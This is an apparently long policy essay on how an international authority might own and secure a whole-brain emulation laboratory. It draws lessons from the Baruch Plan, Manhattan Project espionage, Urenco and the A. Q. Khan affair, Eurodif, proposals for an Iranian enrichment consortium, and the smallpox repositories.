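In 1946 all the important plants were in the United States, and the consultants did not think other countries would feel safe while that remained so. They wanted the authority, under its charter, to spread mines, reactors and stockpiles among countries to keep what they called a strategic balance.

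Barnard and colleagues did not expect the authority to defend its property, since a United Nations guard at a plant would be little more than a token against the host country's army. The plan relied instead on other countries having similar plants, so that they need not fall behind if one country seized the plants on its soil. The authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material small. Under these conditions, Barnard and colleagues estimated that a country that seized a plant would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

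Wu retells an example that one member gave while the group was drafting the plan. The ruler of an imaginary country, Ruritania, sends soldiers to throw out the authority's staff and take over an atomic plant. He needs about a year to produce a bomb. When the other member countries get no satisfactory answer about their inspectors, they go to war with conventional weapons, starting with an air attack on the plant.

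The 1946 plan is therefore a precedent for one owner but not for one site. A single emulation laboratory in one country would recreate the situation the consultants wanted to end, in which everyone else had to trust the host's good intentions.

But spreading the work among countries would protect emulations less well than it would have protected uranium. When an authority divides a stock of uranium equally among five countries, each gets a fifth. To put five countries on an equal footing in emulation, the authority would have to give each one a complete copy of every file, and a thief would need to break into only one country's laboratory to steal them all. A balance between countries would also not protect the people who had been emulated. If one country broke the rules and ran a thousand copies of someone without consent, the other four could keep up only by doing the same.

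Seizure would also give much less warning. Suppose an emulation file takes up a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. A data link carrying 100 gigabits a second could copy it in about 22 hours, and bombing the laboratory the following week would not destroy the copies. If the laboratory also ran its emulations on site, the soldiers would have working emulations the day they arrived, provided some of the staff cooperated.

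Secret theft of an emulation file might give no warning because, unlike stealing uranium, which leaves a gap in the inventory, copying a file leaves the original in place.

Some warning would remain if the authority kept its files in one country and its computers in another. A government that seized the files would then probably have to take thousands of AI chips from monitored data centres, where inspectors might notice. Unlike the 1946 plan, which gave countries similar plants, this arrangement would give each host a part that is of little use without the others.

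### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch did so on 14 June 1946. He kept the idea of an international authority but made several changes, which Wu describes in detail.

Baruch's most important proposed change was to add guaranteed penalties for any country that broke the agreement. He wanted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their veto over these penalties. The consultants and Acheson's committee unanimously opposed adding sanctions. They saw their plan as a warning system, and the consultants expected a serious violation to lead to war in any case. Baruch thought the plan gave between three months and a year of warning, which was too little time for a long debate in the Council.

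He also weakened international ownership. After mining executives objected to it and his own advisers raised concerns about the rights of private business, he asked instead for "dominion" over uranium in the ground, a vaguer term that let countries keep their mines under the authority's control. This gave up part of the plan's warning sign, because a nationally run mine would be lawful again and inspectors would have to track its ore.

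Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would sign a convention banning atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and then work out a system of control. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors while the United States still had its bombs, and Washington never said exactly when it would give them up.

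Gromyko refused any change to the veto. He later described international ownership as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because it would let outsiders interfere in a country's internal affairs. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but its proposals included almost nothing about undeclared ones.

In December 1946 the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten members voted for it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council sent it back for more work. The commission reported a deadlock in May 1948, and that summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving its reports. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

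### Whether the plan could have succeeded

Historians disagree about how close the two sides could have come to agreement. Wu reports two arguments that the United States missed chances. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control at the State Department, thought the dispute over the veto let the Soviet Union oppose the plan without having to discuss inspection or ownership. He also thought American negotiators should have explored a 1947 Soviet amendment that would have let the control body make some decisions by majority vote. Joseph Lieberman, later a US senator, suggested that the Soviet Union might have accepted foreign inspectors if the United States had recognised its dominance in Eastern Europe. Wu considers this suggestion impossible to prove or disprove.

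Others think there was little chance of agreement. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, describes the UN debate as a debate in name only because neither side showed any inclination to change its position. Wu concludes that an agreement required greater concessions than states had traditionally been willing to make. The Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* support this view. According to the collection's summary, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

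In *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, Chace (1996) suggests the largest benefit, that the Cold War might never have happened if Acheson had succeeded. This doesn't show that success was likely, and Chace too blames the plan's defeat on the growing hostility between the two powers.

The pessimists have the better case. A more flexible negotiator might have removed the quarrel over the veto, but the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb and had good reason to expect one soon. Under the plan, it would have had to stop, let foreigners survey its territory and trust a rival that would remain armed for an unspecified time. American officials overestimated the strength of their position. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. The presidential advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had correctly estimated three or four.

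States founding an emulation authority today would avoid the worst of these problems, because they could agree on ownership before any of them had an emulation to hand over. Agreement would become harder once one country had a scanning plant or a working emulation. That country would face the choice the United States faced in 1946, and its rivals would have the same reason as the Soviet Union to catch up before they signed.

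Foreign access would be as contentious as it was in 1946, because even a single owner has to look for secret sites on other countries' territory. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviews this period for lessons about governing new technologies and finds that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support. That support would not be enough, however. Baruch's plan received ten of twelve votes, but the Soviet Union, which was building a bomb, was one of the two countries that abstained.

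## The Manhattan Project: speed, spies and the exclusion of Britain

The American monopoly that the 1946 plan would have ended came from a single secret programme, the Manhattan Project. The US Army ran it with British and Canadian partners from 1942 to the end of 1946. Its speed is an argument for a single emulation laboratory. But Soviet spies stole the design of the project's more advanced bomb, and within a year of the war's end the United States had cut off Britain, its main partner.

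### Cost, size and speed

The project took 22 months to reach its peak of 125,310 employees, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), which draws on the project's personnel records. Workers left and were replaced so quickly that about half a million people, or one in every 250 Americans, had taken part by August 1945. The first test explosion came on 16 July 1945, less than three years after General Groves took charge, and the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki followed within a month.

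Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 prices.

| Site | Main work | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
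| Elsewhere | Other research, materials, overhead | $237 million | 13% |

The project had one owner but several main sites, and private companies built and ran much of it under contract. Los Alamos, the best-known site, employed a couple of thousand people at most.

Los Alamos and the separate research budget together took about 8% of the Manhattan Project's money. Most of the rest paid for plants, and a government at war can hurry construction by outbidding everyone else for labour and steel. Money might speed up the building of a brain-scanning plant in the same way. It probably would not speed up learning the rules by which connections between neurons change, because that depends on experiments nobody yet knows how to do well. The project is therefore good evidence that a single programme can build quickly, but weaker evidence that it can speed up neuroscience.

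### Paying for several methods at once

When the project began, nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work on an industrial scale, and the project eventually paid for three at Oak Ridge. The K-25 plant forced uranium gas through porous barriers, Y-12 separated the isotopes with magnets, and S-50 used differences in temperature. Building only K-25 would have saved about $493 million, a quarter of the project's cost, but would have left plutonium as the only fallback.

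Los Alamos also worked on two bomb designs. In the gun design, an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. In the implosion design, explosives around a core squeeze it from all sides. The gun looked simpler, so William "Deke" Parsons, who ran the weapons work, gave implosion a low priority. According to a history by the US Department of Energy, the physicist Seth Neddermeyer kept testing it in relative obscurity. Late in 1943 the visiting mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that a faster implosion would need less material and could use plutonium of lower purity. This persuaded Oppenheimer to put a stronger team on it.

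In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium made in a reactor contained too much of the isotope plutonium-240. In a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of plutonium into another, the isotope would start the chain reaction early and the pieces would melt before they met. Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory that month, creating one division to design an implosion bomb and another to develop its explosives. The laboratory tested a plutonium implosion bomb on 16 July 1945.

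A single programme can therefore keep rival methods going if it pays for them. It can also nearly lose one, as when implosion depended for a time on a physicist whose superiors thought his work unimportant. With several laboratories, one director may support a method that another neglects.

An emulation laboratory could afford to have a second team duplicate the modelling. On the sceptics' figures, a million measurements of how neurons change would cost about a fortieth as much as the cheapest scan. Judging between the teams would be harder than at Los Alamos, where a bomb either exploded or failed. Two emulations of the same person might both seem convincing for a week, and one might go wrong only after a year. The teams would need separate data and managers to catch each other's mistakes, as competing experiments do at CERN.

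### What the spies took

Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, an article published by the Los Alamos laboratory, counts four Soviet spies there during the war.

| Spy | Job | What he passed | Publicly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British team | A detailed description and sketch of the plutonium bomb | February 1950 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Sketches of moulds for the implosion explosives | Summer 1950 |
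| Theodore Hall | Physicist | An update on the plutonium bomb | Mid-1990s |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician | Not known in detail | 2019 |

Fuchs did the most damage. He was spying in Britain before he joined the project, and he reached Los Alamos in 1944. He understood the theory of implosion, whereas Greenglass could describe only the parts he helped make. A notebook among papers from a Soviet spy ring in Canada contained Fuchs's name, but Time's *SPIES* reports that four years passed before his arrest. American and British investigators identified him in August 1949 with the help of decrypted Soviet cables.

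According to the Nuclear Museum, Fuchs recognised a photograph of his courier, Harry Gold, after confessing, and Gold led the FBI to Greenglass. In an August 1950 memorandum, the codebreakers' agency, AFSA (1950), stated that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the ring. Hall was still free and never faced charges.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, closely modelled on the American plutonium one, on 29 August 1949. Spying saved it between one and three years, by most estimates. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, credited Fuchs with one to two years in an interview covered by the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (November 1950). The historian David Holloway thinks the stolen secrets saved months or even years. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's summary of his research, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best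 estimate of when the Soviet Union could have had a bomb without them.

Another historian, John Earl Haynes, goes further in the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*, saying that spying let the Soviet Union build its bomb with a fraction of the time and manpower the Americans had needed. The available figures don't support this. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, slightly more than on the American one. In a 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Rudolf Peierls noted that the Soviet crash programme took four years, about as long as the American project. The Soviets, however, were working in a country that the war had devastated.

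The spies would have saved the Soviet Union more time if it had needed only a design. But it also had to find uranium, and its plutonium reactor did not start until June 1948. Its leaders also distrusted the stolen information. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the programme, suspected that the reports were a trap to make the country waste money. Soviet scientists checked Fuchs's description of the bomb for themselves.

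Someone who stole an emulation laboratory's methods would be in a similar position, because they would still have to build a scanning plant. They would have far less left to do if they stole a finished emulation file. They would need enough chips to run it, and running it would show whether it was genuine.

### What vetting and compartments achieved

Security on the project was strict by the standards of the time. The project's official history, summarised in FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), records over 1,500 leaks, most of them apparently caused by carelessness. In one case, agents traced Protestant sermons about uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. Agents also handled about 200 cases of suspected sabotage and about 100 of suspected espionage. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*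 (2014) calls the espionage cases confirmed, but the official history describes them as suspected.

All this activity gave officials too much confidence. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes the internal history, in which officials concluded that they had prevented "any substantial amount" of information from being passed. They had paid too little attention to the Soviet Union, which was then an ally. Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, describes the display of secrecy at Los Alamos as security theatre that caught no spies.

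The Americans also relied on their partners' vetting. Fuchs arrived as a member of the British team, and as late as 1950 the American agency that had taken over the project accepted the clearances Britain and Canada gave their own staff. If an international emulation laboratory did the same, its vetting would be only as strict as that of its least careful member. But excluding foreigners would have stopped just one of the four known spies, because Hall, Greenglass and Seborer were American.

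Compartments, which limit each worker to the information needed for one job, kept the number of well-informed people small. Dean estimated in 1950 that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb. Fuchs had been one of the well-informed, with knowledge from two compartments, because before Los Alamos he had worked on gaseous diffusion, the method used at K-25. An emulation laboratory could reduce this danger by forbidding staff to move between, say, the team that stores the files and the team that runs them, but fewer people would then be able to notice a fault that affects both.

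The danger from insiders also grows with time. Suppose a laboratory employs 2,000 people and replaces a tenth of them every year. After 30 years, 8,000 people will have worked there, and each may remember how to do something that the treaty forbids elsewhere. The Manhattan Project failed to keep its main secrets even for the three years it needed to.

Secrecy could protect a spy even after officers had identified him. American counterintelligence discovered during the war that Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, was working for the Soviet Union. The historian Harvey Klehr told Pruitt, for a History.com article, that officials did not want Hiskey arrested because charging him would have revealed the project. An emulation laboratory set up by public treaty would not have this problem, since its existence would be known, but prosecutors would still need a way to present evidence about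 secret methods in court.

FAS noted in 1994 that the atomic spies acted without thought of financial gain, and that some may have wanted to prevent one side from having a monopoly. International ownership would weaken that motive, because there would be no national monopoly to break. Other motives would remain, as when a thief took centrifuge designs from Urenco, an enrichment company with three governments behind it. Emulation might also create a new motive, if a staff member came to believe that the emulated people were prisoners and copied a file to free them.

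Secrecy even helped to alert the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics and correctly inferred a secret project. Inspectors could look for hidden emulation work in the same way. The field is so small that they would have reason to visit a group of specialists who suddenly stopped publishing.

### How Britain lost its place

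Britain began ahead of the United States. In 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch, both refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make a powerful bomb, and in 1941 Britain became the first country to decide to build one. Roosevelt then proposed a joint project. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* explains that the British showed no enthusiasm because they thought they were ahead. A year later they had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot enrichment plant, and the Americans had become reluctant.

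In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against a third, or give a third country information about it, without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same problem could exchange ideas freely, but sharing information about large plants would depend on separate arrangements. Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war. A year later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, they agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides chose to end it.

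Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the second agreement. After he died, American officials had to ask the British for a copy, according to State Department records. President Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. When the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked for help with a plutonium reactor, Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, records Attlee's complaint that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was entitled to the results.

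Congress ended the argument with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which barred exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. Passing secret data to help a foreign country could bring 20 years in prison, or death if the offender also meant to harm the United States. Only treaties, or agreements that Congress approved later, could override the Act, so the private wartime promises did not protect Britain.

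Brown shows that spies contributed to Britain's exclusion. The original bill would have allowed some scientific exchange, but news of the Canadian spy ring broke while Congress was debating it, and a section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". In 1948 Britain gave up part of its uranium supply and its right to be consulted about using the bomb in return for exchanges in nine technical areas. Fuchs's exposure in 1950 ended what little chance remained of a joint programme, and there was no lasting agreement until 1958.

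By then Britain had its own bomb. It had started a secret weapons programme in January 1947, partly because its foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, refused to accept an American monopoly, and tested a weapon in October 1952. A country that lost its place in a single emulation laboratory might react the same way. It would have a grievance and some trained staff, and if it built its own laboratory, the original would no longer be the only one.

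Partners in an emulation laboratory could protect themselves better than Britain did. They could insist on a published treaty approved by the host's legislature, and on placing their own staff in the scanning plant and computer centre as well as in the research groups. The host could still break the treaty, so partners could also seek leverage. Britain's best leverage was its half share of uranium from the Belgian Congo, which the Americans badly needed. An equivalent for partners could be control of the chips or of part of the key that unlocks the files.

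Licensed laboratories would give partners more security, since a change in one country's law would not close a laboratory in another. But Britain put its work into the American project because it could not afford its own plants during the war. Countries that could not pay billions of dollars for a scanning plant would likewise have to depend on someone else's laboratory, however many licences the treaty offered.

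## Urenco and Eurodif: enrichment plants owned by several states

In the 1970s two groups of countries built uranium enrichment plants together. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco, a company with plants in more than one country. France built a plant on its own territory and shared ownership with Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran through the company Eurodif. A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, stole centrifuge designs from Urenco and went on to help Pakistan build a bomb. Eurodif kept control of its technology, but Iran never received any of the uranium.

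### A lawful plant close to a weapon

About one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. To make reactor fuel that is 4% uranium-235, an enrichment plant removes about 115 of the other 139 atoms. Removing nearly all of the remaining 24 would produce material for a bomb. A country that makes its own reactor fuel has therefore, without breaking any rule, done most of the sorting that a bomb requires.

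A country with a licensed emulation laboratory could likewise use it for unauthorised work. Joint ownership makes this harder, because the host government would have to deceive or defy its partners as well as the inspectors.

### How the Treaty of Almelo divided control

The three Urenco governments signed their treaty on 4 March 1970 at Almelo, a Dutch town where the company has a plant. The UK government published the text as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). The treaty gave each country the right to an equal share and set up a Joint Committee, on which each government has one vote and decisions must be unanimous. The committee approves the sites of major plants, any transfer of the technology to other countries and the rules on security. According to Urenco's *Annual Report 2022*, the committee still supervises the company, although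 two energy firms now own the German shares.

The treaty barred the partners from using centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A country that wanted to start a new research programme for commercial use had to offer it to the joint company first. If the company did not accept within four months, the country could go ahead alone. An emulation treaty could copy this rule for research on mouse brains, so that one laboratory's directors could not block an unfashionable idea. For human scans the rule would be dangerous, because every refusal would allow a country to open a second laboratory lawfully.

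The partners also promised that the company would not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. They left the checking to existing inspection systems, including the one run by Euratom, the European atomic energy community. No partner is known to have diverted uranium from a Urenco plant to a weapon. This is encouraging, but the promise was not severely tested, because Britain already had the bomb and the United States protected the other two partners as allies.

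The partners agreed on minimum security standards, but each government applied them on its own territory. Inspectors who accounted for every kilogram of uranium would not have noticed someone copying the machines' designs.

### How Khan gained access

Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in the Netherlands and Belgium. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he had visited the plant at Almelo, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005).

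Under the partnership's rules, citizens of countries outside it needed the Joint Committee's consent to see confidential information. Norman Lamont, a British energy minister, told the House of Commons (1979) that nobody had asked for consent in Khan's case. A British government file, summarised in *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), gives two accounts. In one, Khan was cleared only for papers marked "restricted" but worked on secret ones because of a misunderstanding. In the other, he was cleared for secret work, and a security officer later had to retire for not informing the committee.

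Khan's work took him well beyond metallurgy. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge and several more days in a part of the site known as the "brain box". Someone saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. He also took documents home, where his wife helped translate them.

Proper vetting might not have stopped Khan. Under the Dutch system, anyone with a security clearance could see centrifuge designs, but the clearance process did not include checking whether an employee's home country might want a bomb. The British file gives no reason to believe that Khan was collecting information for Pakistan before 1975. India, Pakistan's rival, had tested a nuclear device in 1974, which may have given him a motive he lacked when FDO hired him. An emulation laboratory would need to review its staff whenever relations between countries changed, as well as when hiring them.

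Urenco's partners depended on one government to check an employee, just as the Americans had accepted Klaus Fuchs on Britain's assurance. Urenco, however, already had a rule requiring joint approval, which failed because only the Dutch could invoke it.

### Warnings that stopped in the Netherlands

In 1975 Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, twice telephoned the firm's parent company anonymously to report his suspicions of a foreign colleague, Abdul Qadeer Khan. The calls appear in *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a Dutch interior ministry note on how the authorities treated Veerman. Khan lost his access to the centrifuge project that year and left for Pakistan at the end of the year.

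Managers did not hear Veerman's detailed account until September 1976, at a meeting attended by an officer of the Dutch security service. He said that Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings and that he had been offered free trips to Pakistan. In 1977 he showed FDO's directors a letter in which Khan asked for more pictures. A few months later the firm applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in 1978. In 1986 the national ombudsman concluded that his dismissal was not directly linked to what he had told the security service. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that his reports and his dismissal were connected.

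The treaty required the Dutch to inform the Joint Committee without delay of even a reasonable suspicion of a leak, but they did not. Britain asked for a full report only in April 1979, after allegations had appeared in the press. In December, Lamont told Parliament he still had no satisfactory explanation for the Dutch silence. Tam Dalyell, the MP who raised the case, suspected that the Dutch were embarrassed.

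Ruud Lubbers, Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave another explanation in a radio interview reported in Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. He said the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could follow him. This is one politician's recollection after 30 years, but if it is right, the host country kept its partners uninformed as a favour to a country with no share in the plant.

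According to the British file, Khan used the delay to write to Urenco's staff and contractors from Pakistan and ask for more information, and he could still travel to the Netherlands. Pakistan bought 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges, and inverters, which control the machines' power supply. Britain did not restrict exports of suitable inverters until November 1978. Dalyell argued that British officials would have realised sooner why Pakistan wanted them if the Dutch had spoken up. He was probably right, because officials who knew which design had been stolen would have known which purchases to watch for.

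Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold the technology on. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo* reports that centrifuges found in Iran and Libya derived from a Dutch design, and that the Dutch government left this design out of the version of its inquiry it gave parliament in 1980. Expatica reports that a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but that the conviction was overturned on a technicality.

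A single emulation laboratory would have fewer security agencies to rely on than Urenco did, but it would still have subcontractors. If it bought software or translation from outside firms, it would have to vet their employees as strictly as its own.

### Sealed centrifuges

Urenco later separated making centrifuges from using them by moving research and manufacturing into a joint venture with the French company Areva. The preamble to an agreement between France and the three Urenco governments describes the venture (Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, 2005). The joint venture supplies centrifuges to plants in France and the United States as "black boxes". The operator controls the flow of uranium through the sealed machines, but only the manufacturer's staff may see how they work.

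Inspectors can check an enrichment plant without looking inside its machines. They weigh the cylinders of uranium that enter and leave, and measure how enriched the contents are. For example, 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium contains 71 kilograms of uranium-235. If a plant takes in that much, and its enriched uranium contains 44 kilograms of uranium-235 and its waste 22, then 5 kilograms are missing. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for particles that are more enriched than the operator has declared. Under an approach agreed in the early 1980s, they can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to see whether anyone has rearranged the pipes.

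These checks work because nobody can copy uranium. At an emulation centre, the closest equivalent would be an account of computing time. An operator who had enough chips for ten emulations but declared nine would have to show what the remaining chips were doing. Such an account could expose an unauthorised tenth emulation but not the theft of a file, because copying one takes very little computing.

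Sealing could allow a compromise between a single laboratory and several. One international body could do all the scanning and modelling, then install finished emulations on sealed computers in member countries. Each country could give its emulations work but could not open their files. Knowledge of how to make emulations would stay in one place, and no member would have to rely on computers in another's territory for day-to-day use.

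The compromise has two serious weaknesses. A government that broke open a sealed computer might have the emulation itself, whereas after breaking open a centrifuge it would still have to learn to manufacture thousands of them. Sealing would also hide how the operator treated the emulated person, so inspectors would need a way to speak to that person privately, and the host might object that this would let secrets out.

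### Iran's share in Eurodif

Iran held its stake in Eurodif indirectly, through a company called Sofidif. A report quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* lists France with 28% of the shares, Italy with 25%, Belgium and Spain with 11% each, and Sofidif with the remaining 25%. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif and France owned the rest, so Iran's stake came to 10% of Eurodif.

The Shah lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion in 1974 to build Eurodif's plant, in return for the right to buy a tenth of its output. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini at first had no interest in nuclear power. Eurodif never delivered fuel to Iran, and a bitter legal dispute followed.

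Iranian officials have since used the case to argue that Iran cannot rely on enrichment abroad. The history only partly supports them, since Iran was the one that cancelled. But it does show how little a minority owner can do after falling out with the host country. The plant, the machinery and the uranium were all in France, and Iran's shares gave it no practical way to get fuel out.

The arrangement did protect the technology, because France did not share it with the other owners.

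| | Urenco in the 1970s | Eurodif | Sealed centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of plants | Several countries | France | Several countries |
| Who knows how the machines work | All three partners | France | The manufacturer |
| Main danger | A leak through the least careful partner | The host cuts off an owner | The manufacturer cuts off an operator |

A single emulation laboratory would probably resemble Eurodif. The building, the computers and most of the experienced staff would be in one country, within reach of its police. A single site would rule out the strategic balance of plants among countries that the 1946 plan relied on.

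### Shared plants as a policy

Khan's sales to other countries revived interest in shared plants. NEI Magazine reports that Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, commissioned a study of them in June 2004. Experts from 26 countries met over seven months, according to the IAEA. Their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), set out five approaches, from long-term supply contracts on the existing market to joint ownership of plants.

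The usual argument for joint ownership is that partners watch one another. Engineers from several countries who work in the same control room are likely to notice an unexplained change, and a host that expelled them would alert everyone. A few large plants also cost less than many small ones and give inspectors fewer places to visit. But every foreign engineer who learns how a plant works could take that knowledge home. Countries that already have a plant seldom want to give up control of it, and countries without one worry that suppliers will cut them off.

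Urenco's history supports both sides of the argument. The partnership has lasted more than half a century, but British and German votes on the Joint Committee did not protect documents at a Dutch subcontractor. Partners need staff at the sites where secrets are kept if they are to monitor one another.

### The proposed consortium with Iran

Proposals for a shared plant in the Persian Gulf have faced the same problems. Iran offered to share its enrichment programme with other countries in 2005, according to Responsible Statecraft. In 2023 the physicist Frank von Hippel and the former Iranian negotiator Seyed Hossein Mousavian proposed that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates help fund and own a consortium. Saudi and Emirati engineers would have access to Iran's facilities as an additional safeguard, according to Global Village Space's *Iran offers nuclear partnership to UAE and Saudi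 Arabia*.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, proposed a similar plan in talks with the United States in May 2025, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. An American offer soon afterwards also included a consortium, but the two sides disagreed about where to put the plant. Omani and Saudi officials discussed an island in the Gulf. This would let Iran say it was still enriching uranium and let the United States say this was not happening on Iranian soil, according to the Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*. Iranian negotiators planned to ask for one of their own islands instead. A senior Iranian official said Iran might accept a consortium based in Iran but not one that enriched uranium elsewhere, according to Iran International.

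War has since disrupted these talks, and no consortium exists. In June 2026, Gulf and European governments said that Iran had no civilian justification for enriching 440 kilograms of uranium to 60% (Massoud, 2026, *Gulf and European states raise concern over Iran's nuclear programme*). By October, it was unclear whether the United States still wanted Iran to stop enriching altogether, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026).

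The terms reported in November 2026 concern Iran's own programme. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) relayed a report by the broadcaster Al Arabiya that Washington had agreed to let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67%, the limit in a 2015 agreement. The two governments were also ready to discuss the return of inspectors. On 20 November Araqchi still insisted on keeping Iran's enriched uranium in the country, according to Arab News' *Trump says he wants ‘real deal’ with Iran* (2026).

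States founding a single emulation laboratory could have a similar argument over where to put it. Licensing would make agreement easier because each of the main powers could have a laboratory at home, but each laboratory would then have to guard against its own government. A sealed system might also be easier to agree on, provided members could accept a host for the body that made the emulations.

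### What a member would need from the host

A member would first need control over who enters the laboratory, through a system the host cannot bypass. Sensitive rooms and computers could stay locked to everyone, including a subcontractor's translator, until several members approved access. Staff whom members placed on site would need the right to see the access records.

News of a possible leak should reach every member at the same time. The laboratory could send its security logs to all of them, and employees could report suspicions to an office that did not answer to the host or to their own managers. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, so the office would need its own investigators. It would also need the power to protect people like Veerman from dismissal.

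The Treaty of Almelo is a poor model for handling a leak. It left investigation and prosecution to the country where the leak occurred, and the other partners could only submit evidence and learn the outcome. They could take a dispute to arbitration, but any partner could block this on security grounds. An emulation treaty could appoint arbitrators in advance and clear them to see secret material, so that partners would have no security reason to block arbitration. It could also require the laboratory to store evidence in more than one country to guard against loss. Dutch officials looking into Veerman's treatment could not find the criminal file on Khan, which a court may have destroyed under its normal rules.

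Leaving an international emulation laboratory would be harder to arrange than leaving Urenco. A Urenco partner could withdraw after ten years by giving a year's notice, and the duties of secrecy and inspection continued after it left. A country that left an emulation laboratory might want its citizens' files back, but it could not confirm that the host had kept no copies.

Members would also need protection from being cut off, as Iran was. The IAEA keeps a reserve of uranium for nuclear fuel in Kazakhstan that countries can buy from if their normal supply fails. An emulation laboratory could keep an encrypted reserve of files in another country and divide the key among several members. The members would have to decide how many of them must agree before anyone could use it. If the host's consent were required, the reserve would not protect members in a dispute with the host.

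## Smallpox virus in two laboratories, other pathogens in hundreds

Research on dangerous germs uses both designs that an emulation treaty would have to choose between. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the smallpox virus. For anthrax, plague, Ebola and dozens of other pathogens and toxins, the United States licenses more than 200 universities, companies and public bodies. Both systems are decades old, and each has had serious failures.

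### How the virus came to be in two places

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The World Health Organization (WHO) led the vaccination campaign that ended the disease, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. In the mid-1970s, about 75 laboratories told WHO that they held samples of the virus, variola. WHO was already asking them to destroy their samples or send them to a few well-equipped centres when one of the laboratories caused a death.

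In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died in September, and her mother caught the disease but survived. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a service duct, although a court later cleared the university of breaking safety law. WHO had already judged the laboratory inadequate. It was due to close at the end of the year, and its staff had been doing more work with the virus than usual to finish in time.

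After the Birmingham smallpox outbreak, governments gave up their remaining samples of the virus faster. By 1984 only two authorised collections were left, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and one at an institute in Moscow.

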